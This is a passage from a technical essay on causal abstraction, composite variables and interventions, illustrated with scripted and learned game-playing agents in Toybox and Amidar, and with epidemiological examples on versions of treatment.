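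There are reasons to expect that different realisations of the same composite value usually have different effects. In the second version of the example, the effect is determinate only because two probabilities happen to be equal, and methods for inferring causes commonly assume that such coincidences don't occur. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) calls it highly plausible that the components of aggregate treatments in the social sciences often matter individually. In games, realisations are more likely to have the same effect, at least for immediate outcomes. StayAlive maps every possible pair of positions to one of three actions, so many states must lead to the same action, without any numerical coincidence.

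### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have met the same problem under another name. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011), VanderWeele and Hernán write Y_j(a, k) for the outcome that person j would have after receiving treatment a in version k. If a is an operation, k might be the surgeon who performs it. The versions don't matter for an outcome if

Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′) for every person j and all versions k and k′.

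This condition is stricter than comparing probabilities. If one surgeon would save half the patients and another would save only the other half, their survival rates would be equal, but the choice of surgeon would matter to every patient. A hospital can't check this condition because each patient has the operation once. In a game with fixed seeds, the experimenter can check it by trying every low-level setting from the same saved state.

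VanderWeele and Hernán allow that comparisons between treatments can be meaningful even when versions differ. If a trial assigns patients to surgery or radiation at random and the hospital then allocates surgeons in its usual way, the trial measures the average effect of surgery under that way of allocating surgeons. A patient who can't choose a surgeon needs to know this average effect, and so does a health service, since the best surgeon could not perform every operation. But a finding that surgery is better than radiation then describes current practice, and a rarely used version of radiation could still be better than every version of surgery.

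### StayAlive at a distance of 20

A researcher could easily draw the wrong conclusion from an ambiguous variable when studying an agent such as StayAlive. Tosch's setter for horizontal distance effectively places the ball on either side of the paddle with equal probability, so at a distance of 20, StayAlive moves right half the time and left half the time.

The same is true for a distance of 40 or 60. Only the positions of the ball and paddle influence StayAlive's direction, but a researcher who averaged over many runs would find that it moves right half the time at every distance except 0, and might conclude that the positions have no influence. A researcher who ran the experiment only once at each distance could find an apparent effect caused by the coin.

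The signed distance, ball.x − paddle.x, removes the ambiguity. At +20 the ball is to the right of the paddle, so StayAlive moves right, whether the positions are (100, 80) or (50, 30). At −20 it moves left. All pairs of positions with the same signed distance lead to the same next action, because StayAlive's rule depends only on whether the difference is positive, negative or zero.

For later outcomes they may not be equivalent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the right wall is at 240, the ball moves right at 3 units per frame and will reach the paddle's height in 16 frames, and the paddle moves at 2 units per frame and catches any ball within 12 units of its centre. The experimenter sets the signed distance to +20 in two ways:

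| | Middle of the board | Near the right wall |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and paddle at the start | 100 and 80 | 222 and 202 |
| First action | right | right |
| Ball and paddle after 16 frames | 148 and 112 | 210 and 218 |
| Result | miss | catch |

In the middle of the board, the ball moves away faster than the paddle can follow. Near the wall, it bounces after six frames and comes back towards the paddle. StayAlive's first twelve actions are the same in both cases, so even a fairly long record of its behaviour would not distinguish them. If a researcher had checked the signed distance only against the next action, that check would not justify using the distance to explain why the agent lost a life.

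### Refining the variable

One remedy is to replace the composite with a more detailed one. Doctors can measure LDL and HDL separately, and an experimenter can replace the absolute distance with the signed distance. To explain misses, the experimenter could add the distance to the wall and the ball's velocity.

In medicine this often fails because data are missing. Records may not show who operated, and each surgeon may have too few patients for a reliable estimate. It can also be hard to know when to stop. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner, exclusive and supplemented feeding, and feeding at the breast or from a bottle.

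A game records every version, so the data needed for refinement are available. But each refinement brings the variable closer to the raw list of attributes it was supposed to replace, and Tosch doubts that researchers would find such a list useful as an explanation. Refinement works best when a small addition is enough, as with the sign of the distance. If an outcome depends on exactly which bricks remain, no short addition to the brick count will make its realisations equivalent.

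### Fixing a rule for the realisation

The experimenter can instead keep the variable and specify how to set it, for example by always moving the ball and keeping it on its current side of the paddle. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a similar choice in a study of how heart disease would change if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. One rule raises everyone below 30 minutes to exactly 30 and leaves the rest alone. Another gives each person below 30 minutes a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already meet the target. Everyone meets the target under both rules, but people exercise more under the second, so the predicted benefits may differ.

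A fixed rule makes the result reproducible, but the result then depends on the rule as well as the variable. Suppose StayAlive is about to move right and the experimenter changes the distance from 40 to 20. If the setter keeps the ball on its current side, the direction never changes. If it picks a side by coin flip, the direction changes half the time, and if it always puts the ball on the other side, the direction always changes. Three researchers using these setters could therefore report that the distance has no effect, some effect or a decisive effect on the direction. Each report would be correct for its own setter, but the reports would seem to conflict if they named only the variable.

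Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that the rule can even determine whether a relationship appears to be confounded, meaning that the effect of setting a variable differs from what its observed values predict. In their example, two identical shops each sell two products and want to know how total sales affect revenue. Suppose the products cost 10 and 2, and their sales vary independently with equal variance. In the shops' records, each additional sale goes with 6 more in revenue on average.

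The owner of shop A changes total sales while keeping the usual mix of products for each total, and also finds an effect of 6 per sale. The owner of shop B leaves sales of the expensive product alone, advertises the cheap one until the total reaches its target, and finds an effect of 2. By the usual definition, the relationship is confounded in shop B but not in shop A, although the shops are identical and no hidden factor affects both sales and revenue. Zhu and colleagues also show that, conversely, a suitable choice of realisations can make real confounding among the detailed variables disappear from the totals.

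The same could happen with a game-playing agent. If recorded play and interventions give different results for a composite variable, a researcher would normally suspect a hidden common cause. The difference could also come from how the setter chooses among low-level settings with the same composite value, and in a game this is easier to check than a hidden common cause.

### Averaging over a stated distribution

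The third remedy is to draw the realisation at random from a distribution that the experimenter states in advance. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) develops this approach for simplified models that merge low-level values whose effects differ. Most earlier definitions of causal abstraction forbid such merging. Xia and Bareinboim call this restriction the abstract invariance condition, and note that researchers usually assume it without being able to verify it.

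In their example, insurance plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2, so "set the plan to cheap" is ambiguous. They interpret it as a random draw from the two cheap plans, weighted by how often the customer's insurance company normally provides each. Company A's cheap plans are 80% plan 1 and 20% plan 2, so the probability of a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Company B has the opposite proportions, which gives 0.26. Setting the simplified variable to a constant is therefore a soft intervention on the detailed one, because the plan still depends on the company.

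This complicates the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects claims only through the plan, so once the plan is fixed, the company no longer matters. In the simplified model, the company still matters after the plan is set to "cheap", because it affects which cheap plan the customer gets, so the graph needs an extra arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and prove that the resulting model agrees with the detailed one on every question that can be expressed in the simplified variables, provided that "cheap" always means this particular draw. The proof doesn't show that this draw is right for every purpose, and someone choosing their own plan, for example, would do better to ask which cheap plan it is.

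The choice of distribution can reverse a conclusion. In the cholesterol example, 73% of people with a medium total have high LDL and 27% have high HDL. Averaging in those proportions gives a 0.61 probability of heart disease, above the population's 0.48, so a medium total looks harmful. Weighting the two combinations equally gives 0.45, which makes a medium total look slightly beneficial.

Zhu and colleagues call the observed proportions the "natural" choice. If the detailed variables are unconfounded, this choice guarantees that the effect of setting the composite matches the prediction from observational data. They accept that the choice depends on context, since a different population would have different proportions. This is a considerable drawback for game-playing agents, because the agent's play determines the proportions. Two agents tested at a distance of 20 would face different mixtures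 of states, so a difference in their behaviour might come from the mixtures. If an agent never reaches a particular distance in play, there are no observed proportions for it. A uniform draw over all positions that fit on the board avoids both problems, but it includes situations that rarely or never arise.

One advantage of games is that the experimenter can carry out the draw, which takes a few lines of code in Toybox. By contrast, VanderWeele and Hernán analyse data on 229 older adults and estimate that high rather than low loneliness adds 2.44 points on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). Even if the study measured every confounder, this figure would describe a trial that assigned people random degrees of loneliness, which nobody could run.

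### Which changes count as setting the variable

Because a composite can be set to the same value in several ways, a researcher whose prediction fails can always say that the experimenter chose the wrong one. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines the consequences. It distinguishes actions, which people carry out in the world, from interventions, which are operations in a model, and calls a rule that matches the two an interpretation.

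They begin with an invented dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5, but A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to try again. When he finally produces the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation. Her criterion for a proper intervention on B includes the prediction she is supposed to be testing, and someone who believed that B causes A could have used the same criterion to defend the opposite view.

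Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular interpretation, every model that fits the data from before any intervention also passes every experimental test. They then show that the circularity follows from four requirements that each look reasonable:

- If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
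- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependencies which the model's graph excludes doesn't count as an intervention.

For any action that changes the observed distribution, the circular interpretation is the only one that can meet all four requirements. Experiments can count against a model only if we drop at least one requirement.

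One of their alternatives drops the first requirement and accepts only interventions that cut a variable off from its causes. They use it to refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. In the underlying system, the average heart-disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. In the data before any intervention, the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol, so the model predicts the same rise when an intervention adds one unit. If that unit is all LDL, the score rises by 2, which refutes the model. The total and the score are enough to show this, without any knowledge of LDL and HDL.

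In another of their examples, a figure can go to one of six positions, of which 1, 2 and 3 are on the left. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward of +1, and the others give −1. A simplified model contains only the side and the reward, and predicts that going left earns +1 two-thirds of the time. This is correct if "go left" means choosing among the three left positions with equal probability. If it means taking the shortest walk to the left, the figure always ends up at position 2 and gets −1. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that a model makes testable predictions only when combined with an interpretation.

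For composite variables in Toybox, the setter's code can serve as the interpretation, because it specifies which changes to the state count as do(distance = 20). This is better than a verbal agreement about what an intervention is, but only if the researcher writes the setter before seeing the results. Suppose someone claims that StayAlive moves right whenever the distance is 20. If they can discard each run in which it moves left by saying the ball was "on the wrong side", no experiment can refute the claim. They can restrict the claim to cases where the ball is on the right, but the restricted claim is about the signed distance and needs a new test.

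### Testing whether the realisations are equivalent

Because the experimenter can restore a saved state as often as necessary, the equivalence condition is open to a direct test:

1. Choose a saved state, a value of the composite and an outcome.
2. Generate many realisations of that value, changing only the constituents, and confirm with the getter that each one has the right value.
3. Run the game from each realisation with the same seeds and record the outcome.
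4. Repeat for other values of the composite and from other saved states.

If the agent and the game are deterministic, a single disagreement between two realisations shows that they are not equivalent. Agreement is weaker evidence. If 300 independently drawn realisations all give the same outcome, one can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of the realisations the sampler might draw would give a different one. This bound does not cover realisations the sampler never draws. A setter that moves only the ball could miss differences that depend on the paddle's position, so the test should draw from as many kinds of realisation as are possible on the board.

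If the agent acts randomly, each realisation needs repeated runs. With 100 runs, the observed frequency of an outcome whose true probability is one half typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance. Frequencies of 48% and 53% for two realisations could therefore differ by chance, but frequencies of 20% and 80% are cause for concern. It also helps to compare how much the outcome varies within one value of the composite with how much it varies between values. If the outcome differs as much among realisations of the value 20 as it does between 20 and 40, the composite explains little about the outcome, even if its average effect is not zero.

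StayAlive would next move right in roughly 100 of 200 realisations of an absolute distance of 20 and left in the rest, but it would move right in all 200 realisations of a signed distance of +20. A failed test can also suggest how to refine the variable. Sorting the absolute-distance realisations by the agent's action would show that the ball is to the right of the paddle whenever StayAlive moves right and to the left whenever it moves left.

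## When a model built on composite variables is a faithful abstraction

A composite can replace its constituents in a simpler causal model if, for each of its values, every way of realising that value has the same effect on a given outcome. For example, a model of StayAlive can treat the agent's next action as determined by the signed distance between ball.x and paddle.x, rather than by the two variables separately. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when such a replacement is legitimate. It also covers models with several composites, which can conflict even if each causes no problems on its own.

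### Two maps and one equation

The low-level model L has three variables: ball.x, paddle.x and StayAlive's action. The usual three-line rule determines the action from the two positions. The high-level model H has only the signed distance D and the action A. In H, A is left if D is negative, right if D is positive, and no move if D is 0.

Two maps connect the models. The map τ turns a low-level state into a high-level one:

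τ(ball.x, paddle.x, action) = (ball.x − paddle.x, action)

This is just the getter for the signed distance, along with a copy of the action. The map ω turns low-level interventions into high-level ones:

ω(do(ball.x = b, paddle.x = p)) = do(D = b − p)

Write L_i for the state that L produces under intervention i, and H_ω(i) for the state that H produces under the corresponding high-level intervention. H is an abstraction of L if

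τ(L_i) = H_ω(i) for every allowed intervention i.

On the left, one intervenes in the detailed model and then summarises the result. On the right, one summarises the intervention first and carries it out in the simple model. Starting from the frame with the ball at 100 and the paddle at 104, the two routes compare as follows:

| ball.x and paddle.x set to | L_i | τ(L_i) | ω(i) | H_ω(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
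| (no intervention) | 100, 104, left | −4, left | none | −4, left |
| 140 and 120 | 140, 120, right | 20, right | do(D = 20) | 20, right |
| 50 and 30 | 50, 30, right | 20, right | do(D = 20) | 20, right |
| 60 and 100 | 60, 100, left | −40, left | do(D = −40) | −40, left |
| 80 and 80 | 80, 80, no move | 0, no move | do(D = 0) | 0, no move |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, and they would agree for any other positions, because b is less than p exactly when b − p is negative. The absolute distance fails the same check, because StayAlive can move either way at the same distance.

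The table has no row for do(ball.x = 140), the simplest edit an experimenter could make. According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), a low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if the low-level states compatible with it correspond exactly to the states compatible with some high-level intervention. If the board is 240 units wide and the ball is at 140, the distance can be anything from −100 to 140, depending on the paddle, so do(ball.x = 140) doesn't match any setting of D. The experimenter can fix this by also setting the paddle to its current position. In the frame above, do(ball.x = 140, paddle.x = 104) makes the same edit and corresponds to do(D = 36). This requires the ordinary do-operator, since AutoExp's definition of a valid intervention doesn't allow setting a variable to the value it already has.

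*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a voting example in which only some interventions on a detailed model carry over to a simpler one. The detailed model contains 99 voters and two advertisements, and the simpler one replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but making voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in the simpler model because it fixes only part of a group's total.

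Whether a model is an abstraction also depends on which outcomes it includes. If H also had to predict whether StayAlive catches the ball, it would not be an abstraction, because the same signed distance, +20, led to a miss in the middle of the board and a catch near the wall.

### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition that later ones developed from. Its models contain noise, so an "exact transformation" requires the two routes to produce the same probability distribution, not the same state. Under ω, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise nobody could carry it out. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention consists of another plus something extra, the same must hold for their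 high-level counterparts.

An example shows why the second condition is needed. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level variable Y is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, which corresponds to do(Y = 1). Setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0, which corresponds to do(Y = 0). In the detailed model, the second intervention only adds to the first, but in the high-level model the two interventions set Y to different values. The distributions match in both cases, so only the condition on order rules out this mapping.

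Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that a model of averages can be exact. Suppose n causes affect m outcomes linearly, and each cause's effects on the outcomes add up to the same total, a. Then the average outcome equals an/m times the average cause, plus noise. (Their paper prints the coefficient as a/m, omitting the factor of n, but Beckers and Halpern give it correctly.) It doesn't matter which causes contribute to the average, because a unit of any cause has the same total effect. Total cholesterol fails this condition, since LDL and HDL have opposite effects on heart disease. The theorem also assumes that each intervention sets all the causes, all the outcomes, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues note that allowing more interventions would make the transformation inexact.

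Beckers and Halpern argue that this definition is too permissive, for two reasons. First, a convenient noise distribution can hide real differences. For example, suppose StayAlive's paddle always starts at the far left and experimenters only move the ball, always to the right of the paddle. A model in which the agent always moves right would then match every experiment. Their "uniform transformation" excludes such cases by requiring that a match be possible for every distribution of the low-level noise.

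The second reason is that one can choose ω separately from τ. If the paddle always happened to be at 100, one could pair do(ball.x = 140) with do(D = 40), and the results would agree. But this would hide the fact that the intervention sets the distance only because of where the paddle is. In Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstraction, ω follows from τ by the rule about compatible states, which rules out such a pairing. According to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), a strong abstraction must also cover all high-level interventions.

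Constructive abstraction adds a condition on τ. It divides the low-level variables into groups that don't overlap, one for each high-level variable, plus an optional group of variables to ignore. Each high-level variable's value must depend only on its own group. In the StayAlive example, D's group is {ball.x, paddle.x}, A's group is the low-level action, and the ignored group contains the rest of the game's state.

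Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic one. Beckers and Halpern also conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive.

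The equivalence of realisations is a special case of this theory. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) finds that merging several versions of a treatment into one gives a constructive abstraction as long as, for each individual, all versions lead to the same outcome. VanderWeele and Hernán give the same condition for versions not to matter.

*Causal Abstraction* gives the most general of these accounts and shows that every constructive map combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values. For StayAlive, the first operation drops more than 1,500 attributes and leaves the two positions. The second merges these into one variable whose values are pairs of positions. If positions are whole numbers from 0 to 240, there are 241² = 58,081 pairs. The third merges pairs with the same difference, which leaves 481 signed distances.

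One could go further and keep only the sign of the distance, which has three values and predicts the next action just as well. A philosophical example in the same paper suggests a reason to do so. If a bird pecks at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Saying that StayAlive moved right because the distance was +20 is misleading in the same way.

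### Approximate abstraction

All these definitions are all-or-nothing, and few useful simplifications of real systems would satisfy them. The main example in Beckers and colleagues is a climate model, developed by other researchers, that summarises wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific in two variables that take far fewer values. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The model's predictions were informative but only approximately right.

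*Causal Abstraction* quantifies how far a model is from exact by combining a measure of the difference between τ(L_i) and H_ω(i), a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. Beckers and colleagues use the largest difference that any intervention produces. The choice matters, for example, when H must also predict the next frame's distance.

Suppose again that the right wall is at 240, the ball moves right at 3 units per frame, and the paddle follows at 2. If the high-level model contains the signed distance and the ball's velocity but not the wall, it predicts that a distance of 20 will become 20 + 3 − 2 = 21. This prediction is right for 218 of the 221 whole-number ball positions that leave room for a paddle 20 units to the left. When the ball is at 238, 239 or 240, it bounces, and the next distance is 19, 17 or 15, respectively.

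The model is therefore exactly right in 98.6% of cases, with a mean error of about 0.05 units and a maximum error of 6. If only the ten positions closest to the wall were tested, it would be right in 70% of cases, with a mean error of 1.2. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of interventions used to measure it.

### Composites that share constituents

Constructive abstraction doesn't allow two high-level variables to share a constituent, which rules out many natural combinations of composites. For example, signed distance and paddle position both use paddle.x. Suppose the setter for the distance moves only the ball, and the experimenter wants a distance of 20 with the paddle at 60. If the ball starts at 100 and the paddle at 104, setting the distance first moves the ball to 124. Moving the paddle to 60 then changes the distance to 64, which overrides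 the first intervention. In the other order, the paddle moves to 60, the ball moves to 80, and both variables have the right values.

*Causal Abstraction* identifies two basic properties of ordinary interventions. If two interventions set different variables, their order doesn't matter, and if they set the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one. Interventions on distance and paddle position fit neither pattern, because these are supposed to be different variables but the order of setting them matters. A researcher can check whether order matters for any pair of setters by running them in both orders and comparing the resulting states.

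Checking for shared constituents is even easier, because it only requires comparing lists:

| High-level variables | Shared constituents | Separate groups? |
|---|---|---|
| signed distance, top-row colour, lives | none | yes |
| top-row colour, number of remaining bricks | none | yes |
| horizontal distance, vertical distance | none | yes |
| signed distance, paddle position | paddle.x | no |
| top-row colour, third-column colour | three colour values of one brick | no |
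| remaining bricks, remaining top-row bricks | 18 true/false values | no |

The second pair passes even though both variables describe bricks, because one uses their colours and the other uses whether they are still there. Larger sets can also pass. One experiment with AutoExp used eleven atomic attributes and three composites (the Euclidean distance, the top-row colour and the arrangement of the wall), and no two of these fourteen variables overlap. A constructive abstraction requires separate groups, but the equation must also hold. For instance, Euclidean distance can't predict StayAlive's direction, even when it doesn't overlap with any other variable.

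Whether a composite is type 1 or type 2 doesn't matter here. A setter may process its own constituents in a particular order, because ω depends only on their final values. Conversely, the colours of a row and a column are both order-independent composites, but the brick where they cross takes whichever colour the experimenter sets last.

If two composites overlap, the simplest solution is never to set both in the same run. AutoExp does this by changing one variable at a time. Each composite can then have its own small model, but the experiments can't show how the two variables interact. Another solution is to redefine one of them. For example, the number of remaining bricks overlaps with the number in the top row, so a model can instead use the number in the top row and the number below it, and add them to get the total.

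A third solution is to change coordinates. The ball's and paddle's positions contain exactly the same information as the distance D and the paddle's position P, since ball.x = P + D. *Causal Abstraction* calls such a one-to-one rewriting a bijective translation and proves that it is always an exact transformation. In the new coordinates, setting P means leaving D unchanged, so the ball has to move along with the paddle:

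| When the paddle is set, the ball | Distance first, then paddle | Paddle first, then distance |
|---|---|---|
| stays where it is | (124, 60), distance 64 | (80, 60), distance 20 |
| moves with the paddle | (80, 60), distance 20 | (80, 60), distance 20 |

The order no longer matters, but "set the paddle to 60" now means something different. Even "change the distance and nothing else" is ambiguous until the other variables are specified. If the coordinates are D and P, P stays at 104, and setting the distance to 20 changes (100, 104) to (124, 104). If D is instead paired with the midpoint between ball and paddle, the midpoint stays at 102, and the result is (112, 92).

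The walls also make the allowed values of D depend on P. With the paddle at 100, a distance of 200 would put the ball at 300, outside the walls.

Changing coordinates doesn't help when a model has more variables than an experimenter can set independently. For example, an experimenter can't independently set the distance, the paddle's position and the ball's position, because any two determine the third. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about the ideal gas law, asking what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant. A model with such variables has to exclude some combinations of interventions.

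### Merging equations without losing interventions

When a model drops a variable, it normally can no longer represent interventions on it. *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, by Willig, Zečević and colleagues, proposes a way to keep those interventions. Its example is a row of dominoes in which each stone falls if the one before it does. If one keeps only the first and last stones, the model becomes "the last falls if the first does", but that rule doesn't cover what happens if someone holds the third stone upright. The consolidated equation adds a case for interventions. If an intervention pushes a stone over or holds one upright, the last stone does the same as that stone, and otherwise it does the same as the first. This works for a row of any length, as long as there is only one intervention at a time.

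Consolidation replaces a group of equations with a single function. Its inputs are the noise and a list of interventions, and its outputs are the variables the researcher wants to keep. For every allowed list, the outputs must have the same distribution as in the full model. The function doesn't have to calculate the intermediate variables, so it can be much shorter than the equations it replaces. But each intervention the researcher wants to keep may add an "if" to the function, so keeping many can prevent any real simplification.

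Willig and colleagues apply the method to a rule-based agent in a small platform game. The agent can collect a coin worth 3 points and a power-up worth 1, reach a flag worth 2, and defeat an enemy worth 9, but the last only with the power-up. The full model has more than 30 variables. Willig and colleagues keep the distances to the objects and the four steps of the agent's plan, along with interventions that prevent the agent from targeting the coin, the power-up or the enemy.

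In the consolidated model, the plan depends only on whether the coin is forbidden. In the full equations, the agent targets the power-up only if its cost is below its reward of 1. The cost is 1 plus half the distance, so the agent never targets it. Without the power-up, the agent never attacks the enemy, and it gives up 10 points because it doesn't consider the power-up and the enemy together. With the consolidated model, one can see this greedy policy without running the game.

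The published result seems to contain a mistake. The text describes an agent that takes the coin and then heads for the flag. In the consolidated equations, the agent finishes right after taking the coin, and if the coin is forbidden, it goes to the flag twice. In the full equations, it also finishes right after taking the coin, but if the coin is forbidden, it goes to the flag only once. There are only eight combinations of forbidden targets, so comparing the two models under all of them would have been easy.

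Consolidation starts from the full equations, so it can make a known policy easier to read but can't reveal the policy of a trained network. It would suit a scripted agent such as StayAlive, where one could merge the sixteen frames between an intervention and the resulting catch or miss into a single function and still be able to move the paddle at a frame in between.

The method also has a rule that would be useful for overlapping composites. Researchers may set a variable inside a merged group only through the group's function, because overwriting its value directly would make it inconsistent with the group's other outputs. If distance and paddle position belonged to one such group, setting the distance would also update any positions it affects.

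### The objection from flexible maps

So far τ has been a subtraction. If τ can be any function, the equation becomes too easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that, with sufficiently flexible maps, almost any model is an abstraction of any system.

Suppose someone claims that StayAlive responds to a variable called "brick colour", moving right for red, moving left for blue and staying still for grey. They define τ so that the "colour" is red if the ball is to the right of the paddle, blue if it is to the left and grey if they are aligned. The equation then holds for every intervention on the two positions, and the model is a constructive abstraction of StayAlive, even though the variable does not depend on the bricks.

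The same trick works even when the variable's name sounds right. We could define a composite called "intention", whose getter runs a copy of the agent on the current state and returns the action it chooses. In the high-level model, the agent does what it intends. This model is a perfect abstraction of StayAlive, of the memorising agent and of any deterministic neural network, but it explains nothing about any of them.

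The stricter definitions don't prevent this. Beckers and Halpern remove the freedom to choose ω separately, but τ can still be chosen freely, and "intention" can have the entire state as its own group. This becomes a practical problem when a program searches for the map. Stanford AI Lab notes that current networks have an astronomically large number of possible alignments with a high-level model, and some may fit for uninteresting reasons.

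Allowing only linear maps makes little sense for the composites in a game, though the usual reply is that researchers must restrict the maps in some such way. This restriction would allow the signed distance, which is a linear function of the two positions, and the number of remaining bricks, but it would exclude the absolute distance, which is just as ordinary a concept. It would also allow the ball's position plus seven times the paddle's, which nobody would use to explain anything.

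A hand-written getter is a better restriction for this purpose. The researcher writes it before the experiment, usually in a few lines, based on what the concept means to people and without using the agent, so the equation can fail. In the second row of the StayAlive table, the ball is at 140 and the paddle at 120, so the high-level model predicts a move to the right. StayAlive does move right, but the memorising agent still moves left. The same getter and model therefore fit StayAlive but not the memorising agent, whereas the getter for "intention" would fit both.

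Even for two positions and three possible labels, there are 3^58,081 possible getters. For any agent that chooses among three actions based on these positions, one of these getters matches its behaviour perfectly. The existence of a matching getter is therefore not evidence, but a match is informative if someone chose the getter for reasons other than the match.

This protection is weaker if the researcher writes many getters and reports only the one that worked. Testing that getter on new saved states would help, as would reporting how many others failed. The getter also must not call the agent's own code, or it could become another version of "intention".

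The drawback of this restriction is that people may not think of the variable an agent uses. Target, another of AutoExp's scripted agents, changes its strategy when the ball enters a box around the paddle. It calculates the box from the positions of both objects and the paddle's width. Someone watching would probably notice that Target behaves differently when the ball is close, but would have to guess how close it must be. If they guessed a box slightly too large, their model would be an approximate abstraction that failed whenever the ball was between the real boundary and the guessed one. A program could learn the boundary from data, but only if it had some of the freedom that a hand-written getter removes.

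## Whether the changed state is valid and whether the change lasts

An experiment can fail even when the setter writes the requested value, because the resulting state may not be valid in the game, or the game may restore the old value one frame later. Researchers disagree about how strange a state can be before an agent's reaction to it stops being informative. It is easier to check whether a change lasts, because one can run the game and see if the new value remains.

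### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) classify states by which policies reach them. A state is on-policy for an agent if the agent reaches it from a normal start with probability above a small threshold α. It is off-policy if the agent doesn't reach it but some other policy would. It is unreachable if no policy reaches it but the game's transition function is still defined for it.

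StayAlive's on-policy states mostly have the paddle near the ball. A state with the ball on the far right and the paddle on the far left is off-policy but reachable, since an agent that moves the paddle less could easily end up there. A wall missing only one brick in the middle, with all its neighbours intact, is unreachable because the ball would have had to pass through solid bricks. Toybox can still create this state with one edit, by setting that brick's `alive` flag to false.

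Witty and colleagues argue that only unreachable states properly test whether an agent has learned something general. In a small enough game, an agent that stores its policy as a table could visit every reachable state during training and learn the best action for each. It would then perform perfectly in both on-policy and off-policy states, but few people would say it had generalised.

Tosch's concept space includes unreachable states as long as a person would find them meaningful. She credits the idea to unpublished work by Kaleigh Clary, another of Toybox's designers. But Tosch also includes any state the software accepts, which she suggests testing by running the program to see whether it crashes. These criteria can conflict. For example, a ball radius of −3 might not crash the program, but nobody could say how a good player should respond to it. A setter therefore needs its own limits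 on the values it writes.

### Small changes to Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of 88 line segments, earns points the first time they cover each one, and dies if they touch any of five enemies. Witty and colleagues built an editable version of the game called Intervenidar and trained deep Q-networks on it. A deep Q-network estimates from the screen how much future reward each action would bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The game is deterministic and always starts from the same position.

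They then made one kind of change at a time before play began. For comparison, they also trained a new "benchmark" agent under each change:

| Change before play | Size | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to the original agent in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line segment | 1 | 94% |
| Start the player elsewhere | any free tile with a gap of at least one tile to every enemy | 90% |
| Fill in line segments | 1 to 4 | 77% |
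| Shift one enemy along its path | 1 to 20 steps | 74% |
| Remove enemies | 1 to 4 | 14% |

In one example, filling in one segment cut the original agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the player slightly closer to finishing the level. Filled segments and new starting positions hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still and often died without covering a single segment.

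The benchmark agents' results show that these two versions of the game were not too hard to learn. The 14% figure with enemies removed is odd, because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Whatever went wrong in that training run, the figure is not a useful standard for what a good agent could achieve.

Witty and colleagues also tested off-policy states. To produce them, they let a human or another agent play for 100 to 900 steps before handing over control, or they let the agent play and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions. In ordinary play, the agent's estimates of its future reward were too low about as often as they were too high. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimates were always too high, and the error was larger in the unreachable states.

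Narrow experience seems to be part of the cause. After human starts and in all the unreachable conditions, an agent that had begun each training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much as the original. Agents with designs other than the 2018 one have this weakness too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several algorithms and network architectures on simplified versions of Atari games. The agents' performance dropped sharply on these easier versions, which does not happen with people.

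### Whether unreachable states can explain ordinary play

The argument for using unreachable states is that some variables never vary independently in play. In Intervenidar's default version, each enemy's position depends only on the time, so the player's actions can't change where one enemy is relative to another. If an agent turns back whenever enemies 1 and 2 are both close, no reachable state can show which of them it reacts to. Shifting only one enemy along its path makes it possible to test them separately, but the resulting state is unreachable.

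Witty and colleagues point out another drawback of off-policy states. A position from a human's game differs from the agent's usual positions in many ways, so if the agent fails there, it is hard to tell why. Editing only one component avoids this problem.

Tosch conjectures that some causal effects can be identified only by intervening in concept space. She leaves the proof for later and says it would need an argument that the new states come from a distribution an agent could be expected to learn. Critics of such experiments doubt that the states come from such a distribution.

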